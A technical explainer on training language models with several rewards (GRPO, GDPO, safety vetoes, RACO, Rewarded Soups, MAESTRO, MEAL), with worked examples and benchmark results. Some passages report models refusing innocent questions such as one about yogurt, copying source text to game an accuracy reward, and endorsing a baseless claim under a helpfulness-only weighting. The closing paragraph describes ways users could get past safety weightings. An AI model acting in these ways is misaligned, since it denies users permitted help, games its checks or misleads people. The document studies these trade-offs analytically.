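$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage $A_j$ is the number of standard deviations by which response $j$'s reward lies above or below the group's average. The further it is from zero, the more strongly training changes the response's probability. With several criteria, developers usually add up each response's scores, with or without weights, and compute the advantage from the totals.

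### Different rewards, identical advantages

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, shows that this procedure can give the same advantages to groups of responses with different total rewards. Suppose two binary checks cover an answer about paracetamol, one for the dose and one for the format, and the policy samples two responses. If one response fails both checks and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better response passes both checks, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are unchanged.

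With groups of two, GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales any gap between the two rewards to the same size, so GRPO learns only which response scored higher. This also happens with a single score from 1 to 7. Larger groups preserve the relative spacing of the rewards, but the advantages still have the same spread on every prompt, so, like QRPO's quantiles, they discard differences in importance between prompts.

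The Nvidia team's method, GDPO, applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}_k}{\mathrm{sd}_k}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is response $j$'s score on criterion $k$, $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, and the mean and standard deviation cover the group's scores on that criterion. A final step standardises the sums across all prompts in a training batch, so that advantages do not grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge. The table omits the final step and gives both checks equal weight.

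| Checks passed by the two responses | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| None; one | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| None; both | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| Only the dose; only the format | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO distinguishes the first two cases but not every combination of rewards. In the last row, the normalised rewards are equal and opposite, so they cancel out. With equal weights, they also cancel out when two of three responses pass only one check and the third passes only the other, although the paper says GDPO would give these responses non-zero advantages. GDPO also doesn't restore differences in importance between prompts, because it still rescales each criterion's scores to the same spread on every prompt.

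A simpler fix is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages in the first two rows then become ±0.5 and ±1. But Liu and colleagues calculate that in larger groups this distinguishes only slightly more combinations than ordinary GRPO.

### Tests on tools, mathematics and code

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, generating four responses to each of 4,000 training examples. One reward (0 or 1) was for correct format, and another (−3 to 3) was for how well the tool calls matched the correct ones. The table shows averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

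| Training | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | Correct format | Accuracy, 3 billion parameters | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% | not reported | not reported |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GRPO failed completely on format when it no longer divided by the standard deviation, possibly because correctness could change a response's total reward by six points and format by only one. Dividing by the standard deviation partly compensates for this gap, because when responses differ only in format, it makes that difference count as much as a difference in correctness alone would. GDPO puts both rewards on the same scale from the start, so some of its gain may come from giving format more weight. Running GRPO with rescaled rewards would have separated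 this effect from the benefit of distinguishing more combinations of rewards.

The second experiment used competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The results on the 30 AIME 2024 problems follow, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
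| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

The smallest model was 6.3 points more accurate after training with GDPO than with GRPO, and Qwen3 was 2.3 points more accurate. All three models were more accurate before training, but they lost less accuracy with GDPO than with GRPO as their answers got shorter. The 2.3-point difference amounts to less than one of the 30 problems, although the team sampled 16 answers to each. With GRPO, the smallest model's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 of the 500 training steps, so stopping earlier might have narrowed that model's gap.

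With the smallest model, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on all four other mathematics benchmarks. With the two larger models, it was more accurate in three tests, less accurate in four and equal in one. It produced fewer overlong answers in every test.

For programming, the team trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a reward for the share of tests passed and another for short, correct programs. In some runs, they added a third reward for code that ran without errors. The table shows averages across four sets of problems.

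| Training | Tests passed | Over the length limit | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, three rewards | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, GDPO's main advantage over GRPO was that its programs passed more tests. With three, its programs passed no more tests than GRPO's, but fewer were overlong or faulty. Adding the third reward to GDPO cut errors by a third but slightly lowered the share of tests passed, so normalising the rewards separately did not remove the trade-off between them.

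### How separate normalisation changes the weights

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) apply GDPO to image-captioning models at Apple and report better results than with GRPO. They also prove that GRPO cannot distinguish responses with the same total reward, even when the individual rewards are continuous. This is a flaw only if the total is the wrong measure. A developer who has chosen weights so that one point of accuracy is worth one point of fluency wants responses with equal totals to count equally.

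GDPO departs from those weights whenever responses split more unevenly between passing and failing on one check than on another. If seven of eight responses pass a check, the one that fails gets an advantage of −2.47 on that check and the others get 0.35. (Implementations that calculate the standard deviation slightly differently give −2.65 and 0.38.) If four pass and four fail, the advantages are ±0.94. The gap between passing and failing is 2.83 in the first case and 1.87 in the second, so the check with the more uneven split gets about one and a half times the weight.

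Suppose four of eight answers give the correct dose of paracetamol, and one of those four is the only answer in the group with a formatting error.

| Response | Number in group | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose, correct format | 3 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Wrong dose, correct format | 4 | −0.72 | −0.58 |
| Correct dose, wrong format | 1 | −0.72 | −1.54 |

GRPO treats the last two kinds of response alike, which is correct when the weights are equal. GDPO penalises the correct answer with the formatting error more than twice as heavily as an answer with the wrong dose. The same effect can be useful when only one of eight responses solves a hard problem, because it gives that response an advantage of 2.47. But the effective weights vary from prompt to prompt in a way the developer did not choose.

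### Safety as a veto

Under GDPO, good scores on other criteria can still outweigh a safety violation. If half of eight responses are unsafe, each unsafe response gets −0.94 for safety. An unsafe response in the better half for both friendliness and format gets 0.94 for each, so its total is 0.94 and training makes it more likely.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, argue that developers should not let other rewards offset safety failures. Their method, T²-GRPO, trains a nine-billion-parameter model to talk to a second model that simulates people with dementia. The method combines five separately normalised rewards for the quality of care, each between −1 and 1. A judge flags conversations that contain a serious violation, such as giving a patient permission to do something dangerous, and any flagged conversation gets an advantage of −16 regardless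 of its other scores. A safe conversation cannot score below −5, so a violation is always worse. The penalty still applies when every conversation in a group is unsafe, whereas a normalised safety reward would give no signal.

| Training | Quality of care (0 to 1) | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| T²-GRPO without the veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
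| T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto cut violations by more than half in both methods. It slightly reduced quality for GDPO but not for T²-GRPO. About one violation per 50 conversations remained, because the veto is a penalty during training and does not block the finished model's output. The patients were simulated, and a model judged the violations.

T²-GRPO also replaces standardised scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −1 to 1. When nine of ten conversations get a reward of 0 and one gets 1, standardising gives the nine −0.32 each and the other 2.85. Song and colleagues' rank formula gives the nine −0.11 each and the other 1, so it still penalises the tied conversations, although they say ranks avoid this. Ranks also discard the size of each difference. Even so, switching GDPO to ranks raised its quality of care from 0.74 to 0.77.

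### When one reward is easier to earn

Lowering a criterion's weight may have little effect if that criterion is much easier to satisfy than the others. In the mathematics experiment, models trained with both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Liu and colleagues then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. The share of overlong AIME answers hardly changed at length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

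One possible reason follows from the GRPO formula. If all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, their rewards differ only in the length term. Multiplying that term by 0.25 also multiplies the standard deviation by 0.25, so the weight cancels out of the advantages. GDPO applies weights after normalising, so they do not cancel within the group, but length is still the only criterion that provides a signal on such a problem.

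The remedy is a threshold rule that makes the easy reward conditional on the hard one, so a short answer earns the length reward only if it is correct. A wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer gets 1, and a short correct answer gets 2. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy, five benchmarks |
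|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

Only GDPO with the conditional reward beat the untrained model on AIME. With GRPO, the conditional reward improved AIME accuracy but not the average. It also made the effect of the weights more predictable, since lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong answers. However, training no longer rewards wrong answers for being short, which may be one reason more answers exceeded the limit.

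Making one reward conditional can also keep two others from pushing length to opposite extremes. In Apple's captioning work, the reward for covering everything in the image favours long captions, while the reward for correct statements only favours short ones. Ye and colleagues therefore reward fluency only when a caption's length is within a set range relative to a reference caption.

### When gradients conflict

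Even well-scaled rewards can require incompatible changes to a model. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator solely on CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its prompt. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3 per cent, but two scores that predict human preferences had fallen by 2.8 and 4.4 per cent.

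Each criterion has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters improves that criterion fastest. Suppose a simplified network has only two parameters, and the gradient is $(4,0)$ for helpfulness and $(-1,1)$ for harmlessness. A small step changes each criterion in proportion to the dot product of the step and that criterion's gradient.

| Step | Effect on helpfulness | Effect on harmlessness |
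|---|---|---|
| $(1.5,\,0.5)$, the average of the gradients | +6 | −1 |
| $(1,\,2)$ | +4 | +1 |

Averaging the gradients makes the model less harmless, although another step would improve both criteria. If the gradient for harmlessness were $(-1,0)$, directly opposite to the one for helpfulness, the model would be Pareto-critical, meaning that no small step improves every criterion at once. In that case, some weighted average of the gradients, with no negative weights, is zero. Every model on the Pareto front is Pareto-critical, but so are many worse ones, because a much better model may exist beyond the reach of small steps.

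### RACO: protecting the criterion that gains least

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, look for steps that improve every criterion. Their method, RACO, needs no reward model. It uses pairwise comparisons for each criterion and calculates a separate DPO loss for each, so one response can win on quality and lose on conciseness. Each update has four steps:

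1. Calculate each criterion's gradient $g_i$ and their average $g_0=\sum_i w_i g_i$, using the developer's weights $w_i$.
2. Among all steps within a distance $c\|g_0\|$ of $g_0$, find the one that most improves whichever criterion gains least. The solution adds a correction to $g_0$, in which criterion $i$ has a share $p_i$.
3. Reduce any share that exceeds the developer's weight to that weight.
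4. Update the model with

$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}, \qquad \tilde G = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\,g_i$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction. In the example above, with equal weights and $c=0.5$, the step changes from $(1.5, 0.5)$ to about $(0.94, 1.06)$. Its effect on helpfulness falls from 6 to 3.8, and its effect on harmlessness rises from −1 to 0.1.

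The first two steps come from an earlier method called CAGrad, and the clipping in the third is new. Clipping keeps the correction from favouring a criterion the developer considers minor. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for conciseness, but their shares of the correction are 0.3 and 0.7. Clipping changes the shares to 0.3 and 0.2, so quality now has the larger share. But because the formula rescales the correction to a fixed length, clipping has no effect when one criterion has a share of 1, as harmlessness does in the example above.

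Chen and colleagues prove that if the losses are smooth and the steps small enough, any point where training settles is Pareto-critical, and the gradient of the weighted loss is zero there. Ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss has the same guarantee under these conditions, because a point is Pareto-critical whenever a weighted average of the gradients is zero. The theorem therefore does not show that RACO reaches a better compromise than ordinary gradient descent. Chen and colleagues also prove that with two criteria, clipping never reduces the guaranteed progress per step on the weighted loss, compared with CAGrad.

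The evidence that RACO finds better compromises comes from experiments that trained Qwen3 and Llama models on 92,858 pairs of summaries. Human judgements decided which summary won on quality, and the shorter one won on conciseness. In 60 per cent of pairs, the summary judged better was the longer one. The DPO gradients of the two criteria for such a pair point in exactly opposite directions, so only a combination of different pairs can improve both. Across five settings of the weights, RACO achieved better combinations of quality and conciseness than a weighted DPO loss or AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO was the only method that also improved the Llama model's preference for concise summaries.

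The safety results were less consistent. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's answers with those of the two alternatives. RACO won most of the comparisons across four models and three settings of the weights, but its win rate was below 50 per cent in six of them, with a low of 43. The percentages are consistent with a test of 166 prompts, which would give each a standard error of about four points. When the developer's weights favoured harmlessness, RACO's answers were much more helpful than those of the alternatives but slightly less harmless, which a developer who chose those weights might not want.

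### Pareto-Lenient Consensus: letting one criterion get worse

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that methods which avoid harming any criterion can get stuck at a poor compromise if reaching a better one requires making some criterion temporarily worse. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, gives less weight to the harm a change does to one criterion when the others benefit enough.

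It modifies PPO, with a separate estimate of the advantage $A^k$ for each criterion $k$ at every token. If $A^k$ is negative, the method calculates the weighted total of the other criteria's advantages, $S$, scaled by the size of their weights. If $S$ is positive or zero, it multiplies $A^k$ by

$$m = \frac{2}{1+e^{S/\tau}}$$

The multiplier $m$ is 1 when the other criteria gain nothing and approaches 0 as they gain more, at a rate set by the constant $\tau$. The policy then trains on the weighted sum of the adjusted advantages.

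Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.5, and a token has advantages of 1 for helpfulness and −1.5 for harmlessness. The ordinary weighted sum is −0.25, so the token becomes less likely. With $\tau=1$, the harmlessness penalty is multiplied by 0.54, which raises the sum to 0.10, and the token becomes more likely. With $\tau=0.05$, the penalty almost disappears and the sum is 0.50. The paper's best results came from $\tau$ values of 0.05 and 0.01. At those settings with two criteria, a negative advantage on one criterion barely counts unless the other advantage is also negative or close to zero. This is the reverse of Song and colleagues' veto, and it is risky for criteria such as a safe dose.

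Tan and colleagues prove that the adjusted update does not vanish at the stalemates they describe, so the policy can keep changing. They also prove, under several assumptions, that the update eventually shrinks towards zero as the possible gains for the other criteria run out. This again leads to a Pareto-critical point, but does not guarantee that the point is the best compromise or that a criterion recovers what it lost on the way. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the leniency might last for a long time when training is noisy.

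In tests with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the method outscored GAPO, an earlier method designed to find steps that improve every criterion. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, it scored 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with GAPO's 5.18 and 8.87, so the leniency did not lower average harmlessness. The paper reports how much scores vary between test prompts but not between training runs. Performance varied erratically with $\tau$. In a test with humour and helpfulness, the two rewards totalled 2.72 at $\tau=0.05$, 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5.

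## Models whose trade-off can be changed after training

The methods described so far fix the balance between criteria before training ends. Other methods produce many points on the Pareto front and let users choose one later. A hospital could choose a cautious setting, for example, and a comedy writer a playful one. The main designs differ in how many models a developer has to train.

| Design | What the developer trains | What the user supplies | What must hold |
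|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | One model per weighting | A weighting close to one already trained | Rewards for different criteria are on comparable scales |
| Rewarded Soups | One model per criterion | Any weights | Averaging the models' parameters gives a good model |
| Rewards-in-Context | One model | Weights, which a formula turns into target scores in the prompt | The range of each reward is known |
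| Panacea | One model | Weights, which software writes into the model's parameters | One network can serve every weighting |

Covering the possible weights in steps of ten percentage points takes 11 weightings for two criteria, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. All four designs aim to maximize weighted sums of the rewards, so they cannot find outcomes that lie in a dent in the Pareto front.

### One model per weighting

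Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, reduce the cost of each model by extending DPO to several criteria. Their method, Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), needs comparisons on one criterion and a reward model for each of the others. Suppose judges have compared responses for helpfulness, a reward model $s$ scores harmlessness, and the two criteria have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. For the ideal policy, the gap $h$ between the implicit rewards of two responses equals the weighted sum of their gaps in helpfulness and harmlessness. Solving for the helpfulness gap and inserting it into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

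$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{w_1}\Big(h - w_2\big[s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big)\Big]$$

The harmlessness reward is used as a margin, which is negative when the more helpful response is less safe. If helpfulness and harmlessness are weighted equally, the first training updates favor the more helpful response with a strength of 1.76 when it is 2 points safer than the other response, and 0.24 when it is 2 points less safe.

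The margin also determines which response the policy favours. Suppose 73 per cent of judges find answer A more helpful than answer B, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, but A scores 2 points lower for harmlessness. With equal weights, the loss is lowest at $h = 0.5\times 1 - 0.5\times 2 = -0.5$, so training makes B more likely relative to A. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the loss is lowest at $h = 0.4$, and training makes A more likely instead. If the harmlessness model's scores were twice as large, the same weights would produce a more cautious policy, so the weights are hard to interpret unless the two models' scores are on comparable scales.

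Zhou and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Alpaca model on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each MODPO model took 4.0 GPU hours to train, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. In a test where the same two reward models labelled the data and graded the results, the MODPO models' trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness were at least as good as those from reinforcement learning. The MODPO models tended to be more helpful, while the reinforcement-learning models were slightly more harmless, perhaps because refusing is easy to learn.

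Models at the ends of a trade-off front are not always useful. In a question-answering task, some models trained with a high weight on factual accuracy learned to copy passages from the source text, which avoids errors but doesn't really answer the question.

### One model per criterion

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train only one model for each criterion and create the other trade-offs by averaging the models' parameters. All the models start from the same pretrained and instruction-tuned network. A user who wants 70 per cent helpfulness and 30 per cent harmlessness gets a network in which every parameter is 0.7 times its value in the helpfulness model plus 0.3 times its value in the harmlessness model. The developer can try several mixtures on sample prompts and keep the best. The averaged model needs no more computation to run than either original.

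It may seem surprising that this works at all. Consider a network with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and these scores:

$$\text{helpfulness} = 20-(a-2)^2-4b^2, \qquad \text{harmlessness} = 20-4a^2-(b-2)^2$$

| Model | $(a,b)$ | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | (2, 0) | 20 | 0 |
| Trained for harmlessness | (0, 2) | 0 | 20 |
| Average of the two | (1, 1) | 15 | 15 |
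| Trained on the equally weighted sum | (0.4, 0.4) | 16.8 | 16.8 |

The averaged model scores 15 on both criteria, much better than the 10 from averaging the two models' scores. But it is not on the Pareto front, because the last model beats it on both. Helpfulness depends more on keeping $b$ small than on the exact value of $a$, and harmlessness depends more on keeping $a$ small than on the exact value of $b$, so the best compromise keeps both small. Averaging ignores this and sets each parameter halfway between its values in the two models. If both scores were equally sensitive to both parameters, the average would lie on the front.

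The averaged model can be much worse than either original if the two have little in common. For example, a network that multiplies its two parameters outputs 1 with $(1,1)$ and with $(-1,-1)$, but 0 with their average, $(0,0)$. Averaging fails for networks trained separately from scratch, but models fine-tuned from a shared starting point usually stay close enough together to avoid this problem.

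Rame and colleagues hypothesize that an averaged model scores at least as well on every criterion as the average of the original models' scores, and that the averaged models together cover the Pareto front. They prove that both hypotheses hold approximately for simple quadratic rewards when the parameters stay close, but otherwise rely on experiments. With a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, averaging two models produced fronts similar to those from many separate training runs on weighted rewards, and the method still worked when they doubled the training time.

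Rame and colleagues report that averaging compares best with separate training when the rewards are similar, which made some of these tests easy. In the chat-assistant experiments, all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in their design and training. Zhou and colleagues tested helpfulness and harmlessness, which are more strongly opposed, and found that averaging two DPO models gave a worse front than MODPO.

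### One model that receives the weights

A single model can cover the whole front if it receives the desired trade-off as an input. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes two designs from 2024 that do this in different ways. One of them, Rewards-in-Context, adds reward scores to the prompts in its training data and trains the model to imitate the responses that earned those scores. When the model is used, software converts the user's weights into target scores, which requires knowing the range of each reward.

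Panacea puts the user's weights for the criteria into the network using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small trainable correction to each layer. The correction is a sum of components, each multiplied by a number that sets its strength. Panacea sets some of these numbers to the user's weights and trains the components on many sampled weightings.

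Both designs assume that one network can store all the required behaviours and switch between them reliably. The training data or sampled weightings must also cover the settings users will choose, or the model may respond unpredictably to some of them.

### Measuring a front

Hypervolume is the usual measure of a front. With two criteria, each model's scores and a reference point for poor performance mark opposite corners of a rectangle. Hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

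| Setting | System A: helpfulness, harmlessness | System B: helpfulness, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly helpful | 8, 2 | 10, 3 |
| Balanced | 6, 6 | 2, 2 |
| Mostly harmless | 2, 8 | 3, 10 |
| Hypervolume | 44 | 51 |

System A's three rectangles have areas of 16, 36 and 16, and subtracting 24 for their overlaps leaves a total area of 44. The rectangles for System B's two outer settings have areas of 30 each and overlap by 9, so they cover 51. Its balanced setting adds no area because both outer settings beat it on both criteria.

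System B has the larger hypervolume, but a user who asks for balance gets 2 on both criteria instead of 6. Hypervolume is calculated without using the setting that produced each point, so it doesn't measure this mismatch. The ranking also depends on the reference point. Moving that point to (2, 2) reduces the areas to 16 for A and 15 for B, which reverses the ranking.

Rame and colleagues instead measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news summaries, averaging scored 0.367 and separate training scored 0.340. On Reddit summaries, averaging scored 1.176 and separate training scored 1.186. These figures support the claim that averaging comes close to separate training, but not the claim that every user gets the trade-off they request.

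### Training on the weightings a model serves worst

A model that takes weights as input is trained on a set of weightings, and Lee and colleagues show that the choice of weightings affects the result. Earlier methods usually draw weights from a fixed Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive numbers that sum to one. With two criteria, parameters of (1, 1) make every weighting equally likely, (5, 5) favours balanced weightings and (0.5, 0.5) favours extreme ones. In preliminary tests, training on balanced weightings worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it produced a model with almost no range of trade-offs.

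A model trained on a fixed distribution of weightings can also perform poorly on unusual requests. If a change improves the model by one point on 90 per cent of the weightings in training and makes it one point worse on the other 10 per cent, the average rises by 0.8 points, so training favours the change.

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training towards weightings with low scores:

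$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\Big[\sum_k w_k\,J_k(\theta,w)\Big]$$

Here $J_k(\theta,w)$ is the model's average reward on criterion $k$ when its instructions contain the weights $w$, and $\alpha$ holds the Dirichlet parameters. The weights appear as a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Each training step has two parts:

1. The model answers eight prompts with sampled weights. The algorithm estimates how changing each $\alpha_k$ would affect the weighted score, then changes $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers it.
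2. The model answers 64 more prompts with weights from the new distribution, and PPO trains it to raise the weighted reward.

For example, if $\alpha$ moves from (1, 1) to (1, 3), the average weight on the second criterion rises from 50 to 75 per cent. MAESTRO updates $\alpha$ using smoothed ranks within the batch instead of the rewards themselves, so that a criterion with numerically larger rewards does not dominate.

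However, a model can get a low weighted score even when it does as well as possible for that weighting. Suppose the best attainable scores on two criteria are (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10). The best weighted score is 10 when all the weight is on one criterion but only 6 when the weights are equal, so even a perfect model appears to do worst near equal weights. A better target would be the shortfall from the best attainable score for each weighting, but finding that score would require the separate training runs that the method is meant to avoid.

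### Results for the adversarial distribution

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B models on three pairs of criteria: harmlessness and helpfulness in BeaverTails dialogue, humour and helpfulness in BeaverTails dialogue, and the quality of Reddit summaries and their faithfulness to the original post. They also ran dialogue tests on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The baselines included Bone Soups, a variant of Rewarded Soups that trains each model on a mixture of rewards before averaging. The table gives averages over five random seeds. The "lowest score" is the weighted reward at the worst of 11 weightings, and the GPU hours are for the harmlessness and helpfulness pair on BeaverTails.

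| Method | GPU hours | Harmlessness and helpfulness: hypervolume | Lowest score | Summaries: hypervolume | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 | 0.92 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 | 1.47 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 | 1.32 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 | 0.79 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 | 1.48 | −0.28 |

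MAESTRO also led on both measures for humour and helpfulness, with a hypervolume of 8.87 compared with 6.98 for Bone Soups. Training a separate model by reinforcement learning for each of the 11 weightings took 102 GPU hours.

Hypervolume can hide poor performance at individual weightings. On summarisation, MAESTRO and Bone Soups were practically tied on hypervolume, but MAESTRO ranked fourth of five at its worst weighting. The two summary rewards conflict much less than the dialogue rewards (a rank correlation of −0.19, compared with −0.66 for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails), so there was less of a trade-off to learn.

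To isolate the effect of the changing distribution, the team trained the same model on HH-RLHF with three fixed distributions. The adaptive version matched or beat all of them on both pairs of criteria. Its advantage was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness and much larger for humour and helpfulness. The comparison with other methods is less controlled because the team had to reimplement Panacea and left out one step of Bone Soups.

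The reward models that guided training also produced the main scores, so the team rescored the existing responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front from Rewards-in-Context shrank sharply, which suggests that Rewards-in-Context had overfit to its original reward models.

This check also exposed a flaw in the HH-RLHF harmlessness reward. When harmlessness had a high weight, policies refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while the new reward model penalised them.

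### Adjusting the weights and the policy together

In *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second network chooses the trade-off weights during training. The motivation is that a response that misses its intended trade-off can still be a good example of another. If a model is meant to balance helpfulness and harmlessness equally but writes a mostly helpful response, training could relabel the response instead of treating it as a failure.

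The method, MEAL, repeats these steps:

1. A small network reads the prompt and proposes weights, and the policy writes a response using them.
2. Reward models score the response on each criterion, and a softmax turns the scores into reference weights. At the paper's temperature of 0.5, rewards of 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness give weights of 73 and 27 per cent.
3. The algorithm keeps the best 70 per cent of responses and trains the policy to imitate them, given the proposed weights.
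4. The weight network then learns to propose weights that make those responses more likely and that stay close to the reference weights.

After training, users can supply their own weights. During training, MEAL and MAESTRO choose weights in nearly opposite ways, since MAESTRO searches for weightings with low scores while MEAL favours those that already make the chosen responses likely. Neither paper compares the two methods.

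MEAL feeds the weights into the policy by adding a vector to the network's last internal state, just before the network calculates the probability of each token. This vector depends only on the weights, so a given setting raises or lowers each token's score by the same amount at every position, whatever the prompt. These shifts can still change a whole answer, because making "sorry" a more likely opening also makes a refusal more likely. But the effect of the weights can adapt less to the question than it could if they were given as a written instruction.

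Xu, Liu and colleagues tested a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on summaries, with two rewards for quality and one for faithfulness, and a four-billion-parameter version on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They compared MEAL with Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and PARM, which uses a reward model to guide a frozen language model as it writes. On 2,000 test prompts per task, MEAL achieved better trade-offs than the other methods between harmlessness and helpfulness, and between helpfulness and humour. It was about level with Rewarded Soups on the two summary-quality rewards. Rewards-in-Context was erratic, in that raising a criterion's weight sometimes lowered its score.

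The paper presents these results as curves, without hypervolumes, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. In another test, using only the reference weights from the reward models worked worse than choosing weights at random. This supports learning the weights, but it also suggests that the softmax of reward scores describes the trade-off in a response poorly. Rewards from different models have different scales, and a high harmlessness score may only mean that the question was harmless.

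### Evidence from people

Zhou and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. For the models trained on human comparisons of safety, they used GPT-4 to judge harmlessness. They used an older GPT-3.5 model to judge helpfulness, because having GPT-4 rate the helpfulness of answers to harmful requests would have broken its content policy. Their question-answering tests, and the main language-model results for Rewarded Soups, MAESTRO and MEAL, rely on the reward models used in training.

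These scores can show that a setting changes the output, but not that users get the balance they intended. A simple test would be to let people choose a setting, show them unlabelled answers from that setting and its neighbours, and ask which they prefer.

### Which criteria users should control

Tone and length are good candidates for user control because the person who chooses a curt or playful answer is usually the one who reads it. But the weights in these systems sum to one, so putting more weight on humour leaves less for everything else, including accuracy. A user who asks for a friendlier answer about paracetamol has not agreed to less reliable dosage information. Separate style controls that leave accuracy out of the trade-off would suit such requests better.

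The examples in the MEAL paper show how the choice of weights can affect accuracy. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model agreed when asked whether travelling musicians are usually unfaithful, and cited an unnamed study. It said it lacked the evidence to confirm this when the weights were equal.

Safety is different because an answer can harm people who had no say in the setting. Someone who wants instructions for a poison has good reason to set harmlessness to zero. The maximum setting also causes problems, as the yogurt refusals show. In another example from Lee and colleagues, a model was asked which animals one can hunt for fun. It listed several when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about licences when the weights were equal, and refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness. A developer might reasonably let a school choose a more cautious setting than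 a hunting club, without letting either turn safety off.

A minimum weight on harmlessness would not guarantee this, since helpfulness could still outweigh it. A developer could instead apply a safety threshold or veto to every response in training and let users adjust only the other criteria. The design also affects how easily users can get around such limits. MAESTRO's weights are ordinary text, so a user could try adding a line to the prompt that contradicts them. In Rewarded Soups, the model trained only for helpfulness is a complete model, so anyone who has the file can run it without averaging in the harmlessness model.

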